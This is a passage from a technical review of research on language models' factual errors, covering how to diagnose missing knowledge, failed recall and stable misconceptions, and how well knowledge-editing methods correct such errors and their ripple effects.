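The third step used four kinds of prompt. The mildest was an instruction to be accurate. A second used the voice of a character, such as an anxious student. A third contained typos and described a weak student called Bob who only needs a bare pass on a hard test. The harshest, called snowballing, began with three wrong answers to other questions, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H.

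Even the mild prompts caused errors. Llama 3.1 normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it gave the Arctic fox when prompted for truthful and accurate responses. Simhi and colleagues then tried to repair both types of error by adding an instruction to answer factually despite any problems in the text. The ranges below cover the three models and both question sets.

| Prompt | Known facts answered wrongly | HK+ errors fixed by the instruction | HK− errors fixed by the instruction |
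|---|---|---|---|
| Request for accuracy | 4–12% | 17–34% | about 2% |
| Character | 4–13% | 21–35% | 2–3% |
| Alice and Bob | 4–14% | 17–28% | 1–2% |
| Snowballing | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1–3% |

The results in the last column are expected, because an instruction can't supply a fact that the model lacks. But part of the gap between the last two columns comes from how the errors were selected. HK+ errors come from questions that the model normally gets right, so almost any change to the prompt might restore some right answers. In the first row, the added instruction was nearly identical to the one already in the prompt, yet it fixed at least 17% of the errors. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead would show how many errors go away without a relevant instruction.

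The errors also differed a lot between models. Simhi and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either. The sets of facts two models knew had a similarity of about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. Among facts both models knew, the similarity of their HK+ errors was only 0.1 to 0.36. If two models each make 100 such errors, a similarity of 0.1 means they share about 18. A list of one model's errors is therefore a poor guide to another's. Classifiers that read a model's activations also detected its HK+ errors better when trained on that model's own mistakes than when trained on wrong answers written for a general data set.

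### Confident errors about known facts

It would be convenient if a model were always unsure when it got a known fact wrong, because an investigator could then find these errors by looking for low confidence. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that this often fails. They named the exceptions CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". An answer counts as CHOKE if it passes three checks:

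- The model answers the question correctly in all six attempts with the ordinary prompt.
- It answers wrongly with a changed prompt, either the one about Alice and Bob or one written as a child asking for help with a school project.
- Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers are spread over different meanings. For each measure, they chose the threshold t that minimised

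(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t),

using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Wrong answers are much rarer than right ones, so without this balancing the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have counted as certain.

Between 10% and 40% of the HK+ errors were above the threshold. The share of all answers is much smaller. For example, if a model gets 10% of its known facts wrong under some prompt, and a fifth of those errors are confident, confident errors affect 2% of its known facts. Training models to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. About 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, compared with at least 0.9 for about 20% of the errors in the instruction-tuned version.

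Some confident errors might be chance results of a noisy measure, so the experimenters checked whether the same questions produced them under both prompts. The overlap was between 7% and 36%, depending on the model, question set and measure. In every comparison, this was higher than the overlap between random sets of errors of the same size, which ranged from 2% to 13%. So a good number of these errors recur on the same questions, and methods that make a model decline to answer when it is unsure will miss them.

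The prompts about Bob and the child are rather odd, so it was unclear whether the result would hold in ordinary use. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with 56 prompts that were more natural, including requests modelled on real users' messages. Confident errors made up 9% to 43% of HK+ errors, about the same as before. The largest model in either study had 27 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for today's leading models.

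A CHOKE error can look like a misconception to someone who tries only one prompt, but it is not stable enough to meet the working definition. The model still answers the question correctly every time with the ordinary prompt.

### A third case

The labels HK− and HK+ don't separate out firm false beliefs, the errors that matter most for diagnosing misconceptions. Like the original neighbour-consistency score, the test counts only right answers. A model that gives a different wrong name each time therefore gets the same label, HK−, as one that always answers "Newton". The second model may have a firm false belief, with the true answer weak or absent.

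*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* explicitly leaves such errors for later work. *HACK* includes them in its category for confident errors by a model that lacks the right answer, but calls this category "uninformed guess". It covers both false information the model has memorised and plausible answers it makes up on the spot. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the rewordings and neighbouring questions described earlier.

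Repeated errors are common enough to need their own category. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples all make the same false claim. Across nine models from two families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

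Tan and colleagues then tested whether standard methods could tell these errors from right answers, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This is almost inevitable, since a model that repeats one answer has no spread to measure. Probes of the models' activations also did worse on self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a probe scored 0.79 on them, compared with 0.92 on inconsistent errors. This drop is more interesting, because it would be expected if the model represented some of its repeated errors much like true answers.

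Tan and colleagues leave the cause of self-consistent errors open and suggest misconceptions in the training text as one possibility. Widely shared human misconceptions probably don't explain most of them, because Llama 3.1 70B made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. However, the Llama model is also much larger, so it would have got some of the others right anyway. Because the errors overlap so little, a second model can help detect them. When Tan and colleagues added a probe that read a second model's activations, the score for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

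*KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies a model's knowledge in a way that separates ignorance from a stable wrong answer. The method collects 100 answers to 20 rewordings of a question and applies a series of statistical tests. If most answers are invalid, or if the answers are spread evenly over the options, it classifies the knowledge as absent. Otherwise, it removes the less likely options and tests whether one remaining answer is clearly more common than the others. If so, the knowledge is consistent, whether right or wrong. If two or more answers are about equally common, the knowledge is conflicting.

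This reveals a difference that a single measure of uncertainty would miss. Suppose one model answers Newton, Leibniz and Euler with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and another with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The entropy is about 1.37 bits in both cases, but the first model is equally likely to answer Newton or Leibniz, while the second is three times as likely to answer Newton as either alternative.

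Xiao and colleagues used questions with three options, so a model could count as consistently wrong because it kept choosing the option that seemed least implausible. They also reworded each question but did not test related facts. A consistently wrong answer is therefore a good candidate for a misconception, but confirming it still requires an open-ended question and some questions about related facts.

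### Where the boundaries blur

Whether a fact counts as known depends on the number of samples and the temperature. Suppose a model answers "Newton" with probability 0.70 and "Leibniz" with probability 0.30. If each name is a single token, the probability of "Leibniz" falls to about 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5. The model's most likely answer is "Newton", and all five samples have a 43% chance of being "Newton" too. The same model could therefore be labelled HK− on one run and fall into the middle group on the next.

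The labels are steadier over a whole question set than this suggests. When Simhi and colleagues changed the temperature, the number and length of the answers, or the worked examples, the labels matched about 93% of the time on average. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when they left out the worked examples.

Changing the definition of knowledge makes a much bigger difference. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using two standards. A model *encodes* a fact if it gives the right answer more than half the time on at least one of two tasks that supply the source article up to the point where the answer appears. A model *knows* a fact if it is right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the article, two in each direction. For the integral sign, that would mean two wordings of "who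 introduced it?" and two questions to which the sign itself is the answer.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to meet the standard for knowledge on roughly a quarter to a third of them. So the share of facts that one of these models "has" could be about 98% or about 70%, depending on the definition. Even the 98% may be too high for facts in general, since Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects and is probably in the training text.

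Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% from the least popular. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least popular. Most models also recalled facts less well when the question reversed the order in the source, but the reversal did not hurt them when they could choose from a list of options. A model that gets a lesser-known fact wrong may therefore still have encoded it.

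Strict marking can also make a known fact look lost. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but got wrong afterwards according to an exact-match test. In 77.3% of cases the problem was the answer's format or length, and a prompt with four examples recovered 90% of the answers. *HACK* also used exact matching, but with very short answers, and a hand check of 40 answers marked wrong found only one that was correct. The risk therefore depends on how closely the prompt controls the format.

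Finally, a model may hold both answers. It might output "Leibniz" when continuing a history of mathematical notation and "Newton" when answering a pub quiz question, with high confidence each time. Simhi and colleagues' test would count this as HK+ or HK−, depending on which setting supplied the ordinary prompt. Recording both answers and the contexts that produce them seems more useful than forcing the fact into one group.

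### From readings to a remedy

Suppose three models all tend to answer "Newton". An investigator asks each model the question 20 times in each of five wordings, then asks related questions about the person who introduced the sign. They also score both claims with a probe that has passed the usual controls, and test for encoding with a passage about calculus notation that stops just before Leibniz's name. The readings below are invented.

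| Reading | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Newton" in 100 samples | 36 | 70 | 93 |
| "Leibniz" in 100 samples | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| Neighbouring answers that fit Newton | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Neighbouring answers that fit Leibniz | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Probe score for the Newton claim | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Probe score for the Leibniz claim | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| "Leibniz" after the passage | 15% | 90% | 5% |

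**Model A probably lacks the fact**, so the remedy is to supply it. Its other 54 answers are spread over various names, its answers to neighbouring questions fit neither man well, and the probe doesn't favour either claim. "Newton" seems to be its default for questions about calculus.

Good evidence shows that supplying facts in the prompt works in general. When Xiao and colleagues gave nine models text that supported the right answer, the share of consistently right answers rose for every model on all four question sets. But this improvement covers models with every kind of prior knowledge, so it doesn't show that the remedy suits ignorance in particular. It also isn't evidence that training the facts into the weights works.

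**Model B has the fact but often fails to use it.** Most of its direct answers are wrong, but its answers to related questions, the probe and the passage all point to Leibniz. Teaching it the fact again might help, but the first thing to try is helping it retrieve the fact, for example by asking it to reason before it answers.

This is the best-tested of the three pairings. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that their reasoning models encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that the models did not encode. *HACK* tested steering, which changes a model's activations while it answers. It took the direction from the mean activation for errors to the mean for right answers, and added a multiple of it to 48 of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens. On TriviaQA, this fixed 13 to 21% of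 HK+ errors and 5 to 7% of HK− errors. The contrast supports the diagnosis, but most HK+ errors remained, and the same selection problem applies as with the added instruction.

Another check is to give the model the first token of the right answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that this corrected between a fifth and a half of 16 open models' errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. Random or incorrect first tokens didn't help. A correct answer after the hint suggests that the model already had the knowledge, but doesn't prove it, because the hint also makes the answer easier to guess. If the answer is Leibniz, for example, "Le" rules out most other mathematicians.

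**Model C has a misconception.** It answers "Newton" in almost every sample, answers neighbouring questions consistently with that belief, and continues the passage with the wrong name. Its modified neighbour-consistency score for Newton is 0.93 × 0.80, or about 0.74, compared with 0.11 for Model A and 0.14 for Model B.

These readings don't show whether Model C has mixed up the two men or copied a popular error about calculus. To find out, the investigator could ask about Leibniz's work outside calculus, such as his calculating machine. People rarely credit that to Newton, so a model that does has probably mixed up the men. If Model C credits Newton with the machine and much of Leibniz's other work, but almost never credits Leibniz with Newton's, the confusion runs one way, and the sensible remedy is to separate the two with contrasting examples. One example might say that Leibniz wrote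 ∫ and dx while Newton put a dot over a variable to mark its rate of change. The set should include plenty of questions to which Newton is the right answer, or the model may just learn to say "Leibniz" more often.

This last pairing is only plausible. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Liu and colleagues in which correct examples kept a planted algebra mistake from spreading, but those examples limited a new error rather than removing an old one. There is some reason to think that stable false beliefs need separate treatment. Xiao and colleagues studied which features of a supporting text, such as its length and its similarity to the question, predicted that a model would move to the right answer. The important features were similar for models with conflicting or partly correct knowledge, but noticeably different for models that had been consistently wrong.

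In practice, the evidence will often be mixed. If a model always says "Newton", answers related questions consistently with that, and still gets a high probe score for Leibniz, it may have hidden knowledge, or the probe may be measuring something else. Reasoning and better prompts are worth trying first because they don't change the weights. If "Leibniz" then appears reliably across several wordings, the model had the answer; otherwise, the case for contrasting examples is stronger.

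Researchers could test the whole scheme directly by sorting one model's real errors by cause and then trying all three remedies on every group. If the diagnosis is useful, each remedy should work best on the group it was meant for. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

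## Whether prior belief predicts that a knowledge edit will fail

Researchers have not yet compared remedies on errors sorted by cause, but they have tested the narrower idea that a model's beliefs before an edit can predict how well the edit will work. The probabilities the model gives to the old answer, "Newton", and the new one, "Leibniz", both seem likely to matter. The first limits the second but does not determine it. A model that gives Newton a probability of 0.93 can give Leibniz at most 0.07, but one that gives Newton 0.70 might give Leibniz 0.30 or almost nothing.

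### Perplexing answers

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, measured how improbable a model found each new answer and called this its perplexingness:

perplexingness = −log P(o\* | s, r) before the edit.

With natural logarithms, perplexingness is about 1.4 if the model gives "Leibniz" a probability of 0.25, 3.9 if it gives 0.02, and 11.5 if it gives one in 100,000. They measured the outcome in the same way and called it ineffectiveness:

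ineffectiveness = −log P(o\* | s, r) after the edit.

A value near zero means that the edited model almost always gives the new answer.

The experiments used 2,000 facts from CounterFact, where every edit replaces a true answer with a false one. They also used HierarchyData, a set of 198 facts built for the study from 99 chains such as British Shorthair → cat → animal. Each chain provides a specific fact (a British Shorthair is a kind of cat) and a more abstract one (a cat is a kind of animal). In this example, the edits made the British Shorthair a kind of dog and the cat a kind of plant.

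The models were GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all small and old. The four methods were ROME, MEMIT, single-layer fine-tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows the correlation between perplexingness and ineffectiveness.

| Facts | Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | GPT-2 Large | 0.482 | 0.236 | 0.288 | 0.640 |
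| CounterFact | GPT-2 XL | 0.158 | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.486 |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.062 | 0.076 |
| HierarchyData | GPT-2 Large | 0.893 | 0.886 | 0.167 | 0.575 |
| HierarchyData | GPT-2 XL | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.148 | 0.381 |
| HierarchyData | GPT-J | 0.454 | 0.755 | 0.078 | −0.019 |

On CounterFact, all twelve correlations are positive and statistically significant, so answers that were less probable before the edit tended to be less probable afterwards too. But the strength of the relationship varies widely. The share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation, is 41% for MEMIT on GPT-2 Large but 0.4% for ROME on GPT-J. The median correlation, about 0.25, explains only 6%. With 2,000 facts, even a correlation of 0.062 is statistically significant, but it would be useless for deciding which edits to attempt.

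Ge and colleagues also tested the old answer's probability as a predictor and found no significant correlation, but they report no figures, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge. If the finding holds, an edit's success depends less on how much probability the model gives the old answer, "Newton", than on how much it already gives the new one, "Leibniz". That would fit the 2021 result from Hase and colleagues, whose editor succeeded more often with answers from the model's own list of candidates.

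### Why a high correlation can mislead

This measure has a serious weakness because it compares the log probability of the same answer before and after the edit. Suppose three new answers have a perplexingness of 4, 8 and 12. If an edit does nothing, the values stay the same and the correlation is 1. A weak edit that lowers each value by 3 also gives a correlation of 1, though the first answer now has a probability of 37% and the third has about 0.01%. A strong edit might lower the values to 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, which are probabilities of 97 to 99%. The correlation is still 0.5, even though the edit worked for all three answers.

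A high correlation may therefore mean only that a method hardly changed the model. This could explain the correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 for fine-tuning and LoRA on HierarchyData. The near-zero correlations for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J could mean that almost all the edits worked. A better test would record whether the new answer overtook the old one, then compare success rates for answers with low and high perplexingness. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not question the edited models to check whether the knowledge had changed.

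Their results for abstract facts are also hard to explain simply. In all three models, the new answers to abstract facts had higher perplexity on average than those to specific facts, as one might expect of a claim that cats are plants. If high perplexity makes edits fail, abstract facts should have been harder to edit with every method. They were significantly harder in only three of the twelve combinations of model and method: MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and ROME on GPT-2 XL. For fine-tuning and LoRA on the GPT-2 models, the one-sided tests gave p-values of 0.96 to 0.99, so the specific facts were, if anything, harder to edit. Yet these four combinations have the highest correlations in the table.

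It is also unclear whether the results apply to misconceptions. Before an edit, a model may give a tiny probability to the claim that cats are plants, but it usually gives appreciable probability to the right answer to a question about mathematical notation. If most real corrections have a perplexingness between 1 and 5, a relationship that depends on values above 10 won't help much in choosing between them.

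### Signs of an entrenched belief

The null result for the old answer is surprising, and other experiments suggest that existing knowledge resists change. In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024), the same three researchers looked for the parts of GPT-2 that carry knowledge. They selected half of the model's parameters to reproduce its behaviour on a task. This half gave the true answers in HierarchyData a higher probability than the other half did. When they fine-tuned each half separately on false answers, the selected half learned them less well. Two randomly chosen halves showed no such difference.

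However, the same thing happened when they selected the parameters for a grammar task, matching words like "this" and "these" to their nouns. The resistance may therefore come from parameters that matter for many tasks rather than from particular beliefs. The experiment also compares parts of a network, so it doesn't show which facts will be hard to edit.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) could compare facts directly because they knew exactly what was in their models' training data. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and marked every passage that mentioned each person, place or thing, including as "the team" or "his hometown". They then tested in-context edits on the largest model. A typical prompt was "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and the edit counted as successful if the model continued with "Rome".

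Edits worked best when the subject and its original answer had rarely appeared together in training. This was the stronger of two effects, and it seems to conflict with the null result for the old answer's probability. Edits also worked better when the new answer had rarely appeared with the subject. That is the opposite of what perplexingness would suggest, if a familiar pairing makes an answer more probable. One possible reason is that Rome and France already appear together in many other connections, which may compete with the new one. But the two experiments also differ in method, since Ge and colleagues changed their models' weights while Gottesman and colleagues changed only the prompt.

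Gottesman and colleagues then tested a predictor from the model's training history. They saved six versions of the model during training and counted how often its answer to each question switched between right and wrong, a measure they called "prediction brittleness". Facts whose answers switched more often were easier to overwrite in the finished model, with a logistic regression coefficient of 0.54 (z = 4.97). If the regression used the number of switches, each additional switch multiplied the odds of a successful edit by e^0.54, or about 1.7, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 63%.

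This is reasonable evidence that unstable beliefs are easier to replace, but it has limits. The analysis left out facts whose answers never switched, which include the most firmly held ones. The edits replaced true answers with false ones. The finished model may also have had some of the unstable facts wrong, in which case the edit had no settled true belief to overcome. The method needs saved versions of the model from training, which companies rarely publish. Anyone without them would have to use a substitute, such as how often the answer changes when the question is reworded.

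Popularity is easier to measure. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) suggests measuring it by monthly page views, the number of links an entity has in Wikidata, or the number of two-step paths between the subject and the object. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) gives examples in which the frequency of the new answer might matter. Edits that later fine-tuning erased tended to involve rare terms, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. Some edits that failed at first but worked after fine-tuning tended to involve common words. This would fit the results on perplexingness, since common words usually start out more probable, but it is based on individual cases, not success rates. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) connects popularity with a different problem, the errors that an update causes in other facts.

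### Confidence and contrary evidence

An investigator can measure a model's confidence without access to its training history. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether confidence predicts when a model will change its answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two options. Then they told it another model's answer and how accurate that model was. The other model was fictitious, so the experimenters could choose both.

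An ideal reasoner would use Bayes' theorem. If its confidence in its own answer is p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, its new confidence should be

p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this gives 0.63, so the reasoner should become less confident but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if p is less than a. The table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when the prompt did not show its original answer.

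| Stated accuracy of the adviser | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is striking because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information. Across all levels of accuracy, contrary advice changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' theorem, compared with only 1.095 times for supporting advice.

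Confidence did predict whether the model would switch answers. The model almost always switched when its confidence was below the threshold and mostly kept its answer when it was above. But showing the model its original answer also had a large effect. It switched after contrary advice 85.0% of the time when the prompt hid that answer and 39.2% when the prompt showed it. To check that the model wasn't simply copying the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues inserted wrong answers to an easy question about even numbers. The model changed 74.5% of these, compared with 8.8% of its own answers. So someone who corrects a model in the prompt would probably do better to start a new conversation than to argue while the wrong answer is still visible.

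Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave contrary advice too much weight. But most models probably have no settled belief about the latitude of a small town, so these results may not carry over to a misconception learned from thousands of documents.

A newer result suggests that a model's certainty matters much less when the evidence is clear. When a single passage contradicted their knowledge, four of the five models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) followed it 96.7 to 100% of the time if their certainty was low and 94.0 to 98.7% of the time if it was high. The difference is small, but rates this high left little room for a larger one.

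The two findings are compatible if prior belief matters mainly when the evidence is weak. Advice from a model that is right 60% of the time is weaker evidence than a plain statement in a passage. The passage's plausibility seems to matter too. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models relied more on their own knowledge when the contradicting text was less plausible, which is a rough parallel to perplexingness.

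All these experiments count how often a model gives way, and it can do so when it was right in the first place. *HealthContradict* (2025), which deals with biomedical questions, defines a measure that is better suited to misconceptions:

share of errors that persist = (questions wrong both without and with a correct passage) / (questions wrong without it).

If a model gets 200 questions wrong and still gets 50 of them wrong after reading correct passages, 25% of its errors persist. An investigator could calculate this share separately for high-confidence and low-confidence errors to test the forecast on each group.

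### Editing errors that models really made

HalluEditBench is the best available test of weight edits on real errors. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it because older benchmarks didn't check whether a model was wrong before the edit. On three older benchmarks, Llama2-7B answered 37% to 61% of the questions correctly before editing.

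They constructed the new benchmark in four steps:

1. They collected 143,557 fact triples from Wikidata on 26 topics, which they grouped into nine domains such as art, health, geography and business.
2. They removed triples with several possible objects. Canada has diplomatic relations with many countries, for example, so a model that names one missing from the answer key may still be right.
3. They turned the remaining triples into questions with fixed rules, and asked Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. Each model gave between 12,619 and 14,366 wrong answers.
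4. They sampled about 2,000 errors for each model. GPT-4o then wrote further questions about each fact, and the researchers inspected them by hand.

Every model therefore started with 0% efficacy on its own set. For each editing method, the table shows the accuracy of the edited Llama2-7B on the older sets and the method's usual rank on the verified errors across the three models.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy on older sets | Rank on verified errors |
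|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Stores corrections outside the weights and swaps in a stored value when a question matches | Not compared | 1 |
| ICE | Puts the new fact in the prompt | Not compared | 2 |
| LoRA | Trains small added matrices | 100% | 3 |
| ROME | Computes a change to one layer | 96–97% | 4 |
| MEMIT | Spreads the change over several layers | 95–97% | 5 |
| FT-M | Fine-tunes one layer on the answer only | About 100% | 6 |
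| FT-L | Fine-tunes one layer but limits how far its weights can move | 54–67% | 7 |

FT-M and LoRA had indistinguishable scores on the older datasets. FT-M corrected only about 60% of verified errors in Llama2-7B and Mistral, and MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount. The two methods that leave the original weights unchanged did best.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the older scores are unreliable because many of the answers were right to begin with, but this can't be the whole explanation. Llama2-7B got 52.6% of the questions wrong on one of the older sets before editing and every question right after FT-M, so the method must have corrected all those errors. Something else, such as harder facts or stricter marking, must also contribute to the difference.

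The scoring method can greatly affect whether an edit counts as a failure. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) notes that an edit can make the new answer more probable without making the model write it, and that a model sometimes writes the new answer and then returns to the old one. It therefore counts an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new answer and not the old one. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) turns edited facts into true-or-false questions, such as whether Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and finds a large gap between the results and the usual efficacy scores. The results of any study of what predicts failure will depend on which of these definitions it uses.

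HalluEditBench shows that edits to real errors often fail, but it doesn't show whether prior belief is the reason. The researchers asked each question once, in one wording, and did not measure the model's confidence in its wrong answer or the probability of the right one. Some of the errors look more like guesses than beliefs. Asked who founded Fiat, Llama3-8B answered "Vincenzo" instead of Giovanni Agnelli. It may well have produced a typical Italian name because it had no better answer. The unedited models also answered some of the reworded and multiple-choice questions correctly, so at least some of their errors depended on the form of the question.

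The data would still make a good test of the forecast. Before editing, an investigator could sample each wrong answer repeatedly, record the probability of the right one, and see which of these measurements best separates the successful edits from the failures. FT-M on Llama2-7B would be a sensible place to start because it has many of both.

### When the first answer changes and little else does

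GRACE was best at correcting answers to the original question, but it made the models worse on rewordings, yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and reversed questions such as "Which company was founded by Giovanni Agnelli?" Only ICE improved these scores by much. The other methods raised them slightly or lowered them, so a high efficacy score did not reliably show that the model had learned the fact.

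Huang and colleagues also asked questions that required two to six steps of reasoning. The edited models mostly did worse on these than the unedited ones, except with ICE, which sometimes helped a little. The unedited models got some of the questions right despite getting the first step wrong, and Huang and colleagues suggest that they had memorised the answers. A simpler explanation in some cases is that the wrong first step leads to the same answer. For example, one question asks for the nationality of Fiat's founder, and a model that gives his name as Vincenzo will also answer "Italian". Later questions lead to Rome, the Colosseum and the emperor Titus, and the answers would be the same for any Italian founder. A question can test whether a model reasons from the corrected fact only if the old and new facts lead to different answers.

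The locality score is the share of answers to other questions about the same subject that stayed the same. On Llama3-8B and Mistral, it was below 40% for every method except FT-M and ICE. ICE changes only the prompt, yet only about 60% of the answers on Llama3-8B stayed the same. Some of the apparent damage may therefore come from small changes in the model's input. A change from a wrong answer to a right one would also lower a method's score.

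Finally, they challenged the edited models up to ten times with prompts such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong. Was Fiat founded by Giovanni Agnelli?" Performance fell quickly for all the methods on Llama2-7B. On the other two models, it stayed almost constant for ROME and MEMIT, while GRACE and ICE did poorly although they had corrected the most errors at first. However, the correct reply was always "yes", so a model that tends to agree would seem to have retained the edit.

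## Predicting what else a correction will change

On HalluEditBench, many edits that fixed the target question also changed other answers about the same subject. An edit can fail on locality, by changing answers that should stay the same, or on portability, by not changing related answers that should change with the correction. An investigator who could predict both problems would know which questions to ask after an edit and which edits to avoid.

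### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses "ripple effects" to mean the further changes that a corrected fact implies. For example, an edit that moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami should also change his league and his country of residence. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, has six tests, which the researchers illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

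| Test | What the edited model should say |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling is Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has a sibling called Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
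| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The benchmark contains 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata and 2,000 deliberately false ones, half of them about popular entities. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only related questions whose original answers the model had known.

Methods that edit the weights averaged between 38% and 66% on these tests. They almost always handled aliases well, but ROME's score for logical generalisation on GPT-J was 53.8% for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

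Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of the failures for each of several combinations of model and method. With ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it wrote something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. So the edit usually changed the model's answer about the related fact, but not to the right one.

These models are old, but the problem persists. *SUIT* (2025) tested newer editors on 100 edits about popular entities. Logical generalisation, which measures how well a correction spreads, was 19% for MEMIT, 21% for AlphaEdit and 26% for the method that *SUIT* introduced. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that leave a stored set of other facts alone. It improved much more on relation specificity, which measures how well an editor leaves other facts alone, scoring 60% compared with 22% for MEMIT.

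*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on GPT-J. Averaged across five editors, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, while 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit made the most of these unwanted changes, at 71%, so its better result in *SUIT* may depend on the model or the choice of test facts.

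### Comparing gradients before the edit

Can an investigator predict which related facts will follow a correction? Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure called GradSim. It uses gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how quickly the probability would rise if that weight increased. For two facts x and y,

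GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)),

where q is the question about each fact and a is its original answer. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model had only two weights. The gradient for "Newton introduced the integral sign" is (3, 4), and the gradient for "Newton introduced the dx" is (4, 3). GradSim is then

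(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

An edit that changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04) lowers the probability of the first claim by about 0.25 and that of the second by about 0.24. It hardly changes the probability of "Newton wrote the *Principia*", which has a gradient of (4, −3) and a GradSim of 0 with the first claim.

In this example, a high GradSim suggests that "Newton" will become less likely as the answer to the dx question, but it doesn't guarantee that "Leibniz" will replace it.

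Qin and colleagues tested the measure on RippleEdits, using ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. They compared it with both how often the edited model gave the correct new answer to a related question in 50 samples and how much that answer's log probability increased. The correlation was always positive and reached 0.85. However, the results fell into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A measure that separates two clusters can have a high overall correlation even if it predicts little within each, so this one may be less useful for ranking related facts once an edit has worked.

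GradSim did not correlate significantly with changes in facts that should have stayed the same. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that GradSim is specific to ripple effects, but it also means their experiment does not support using GradSim to predict damage to those facts.

They then examined three failures, using an edit that makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

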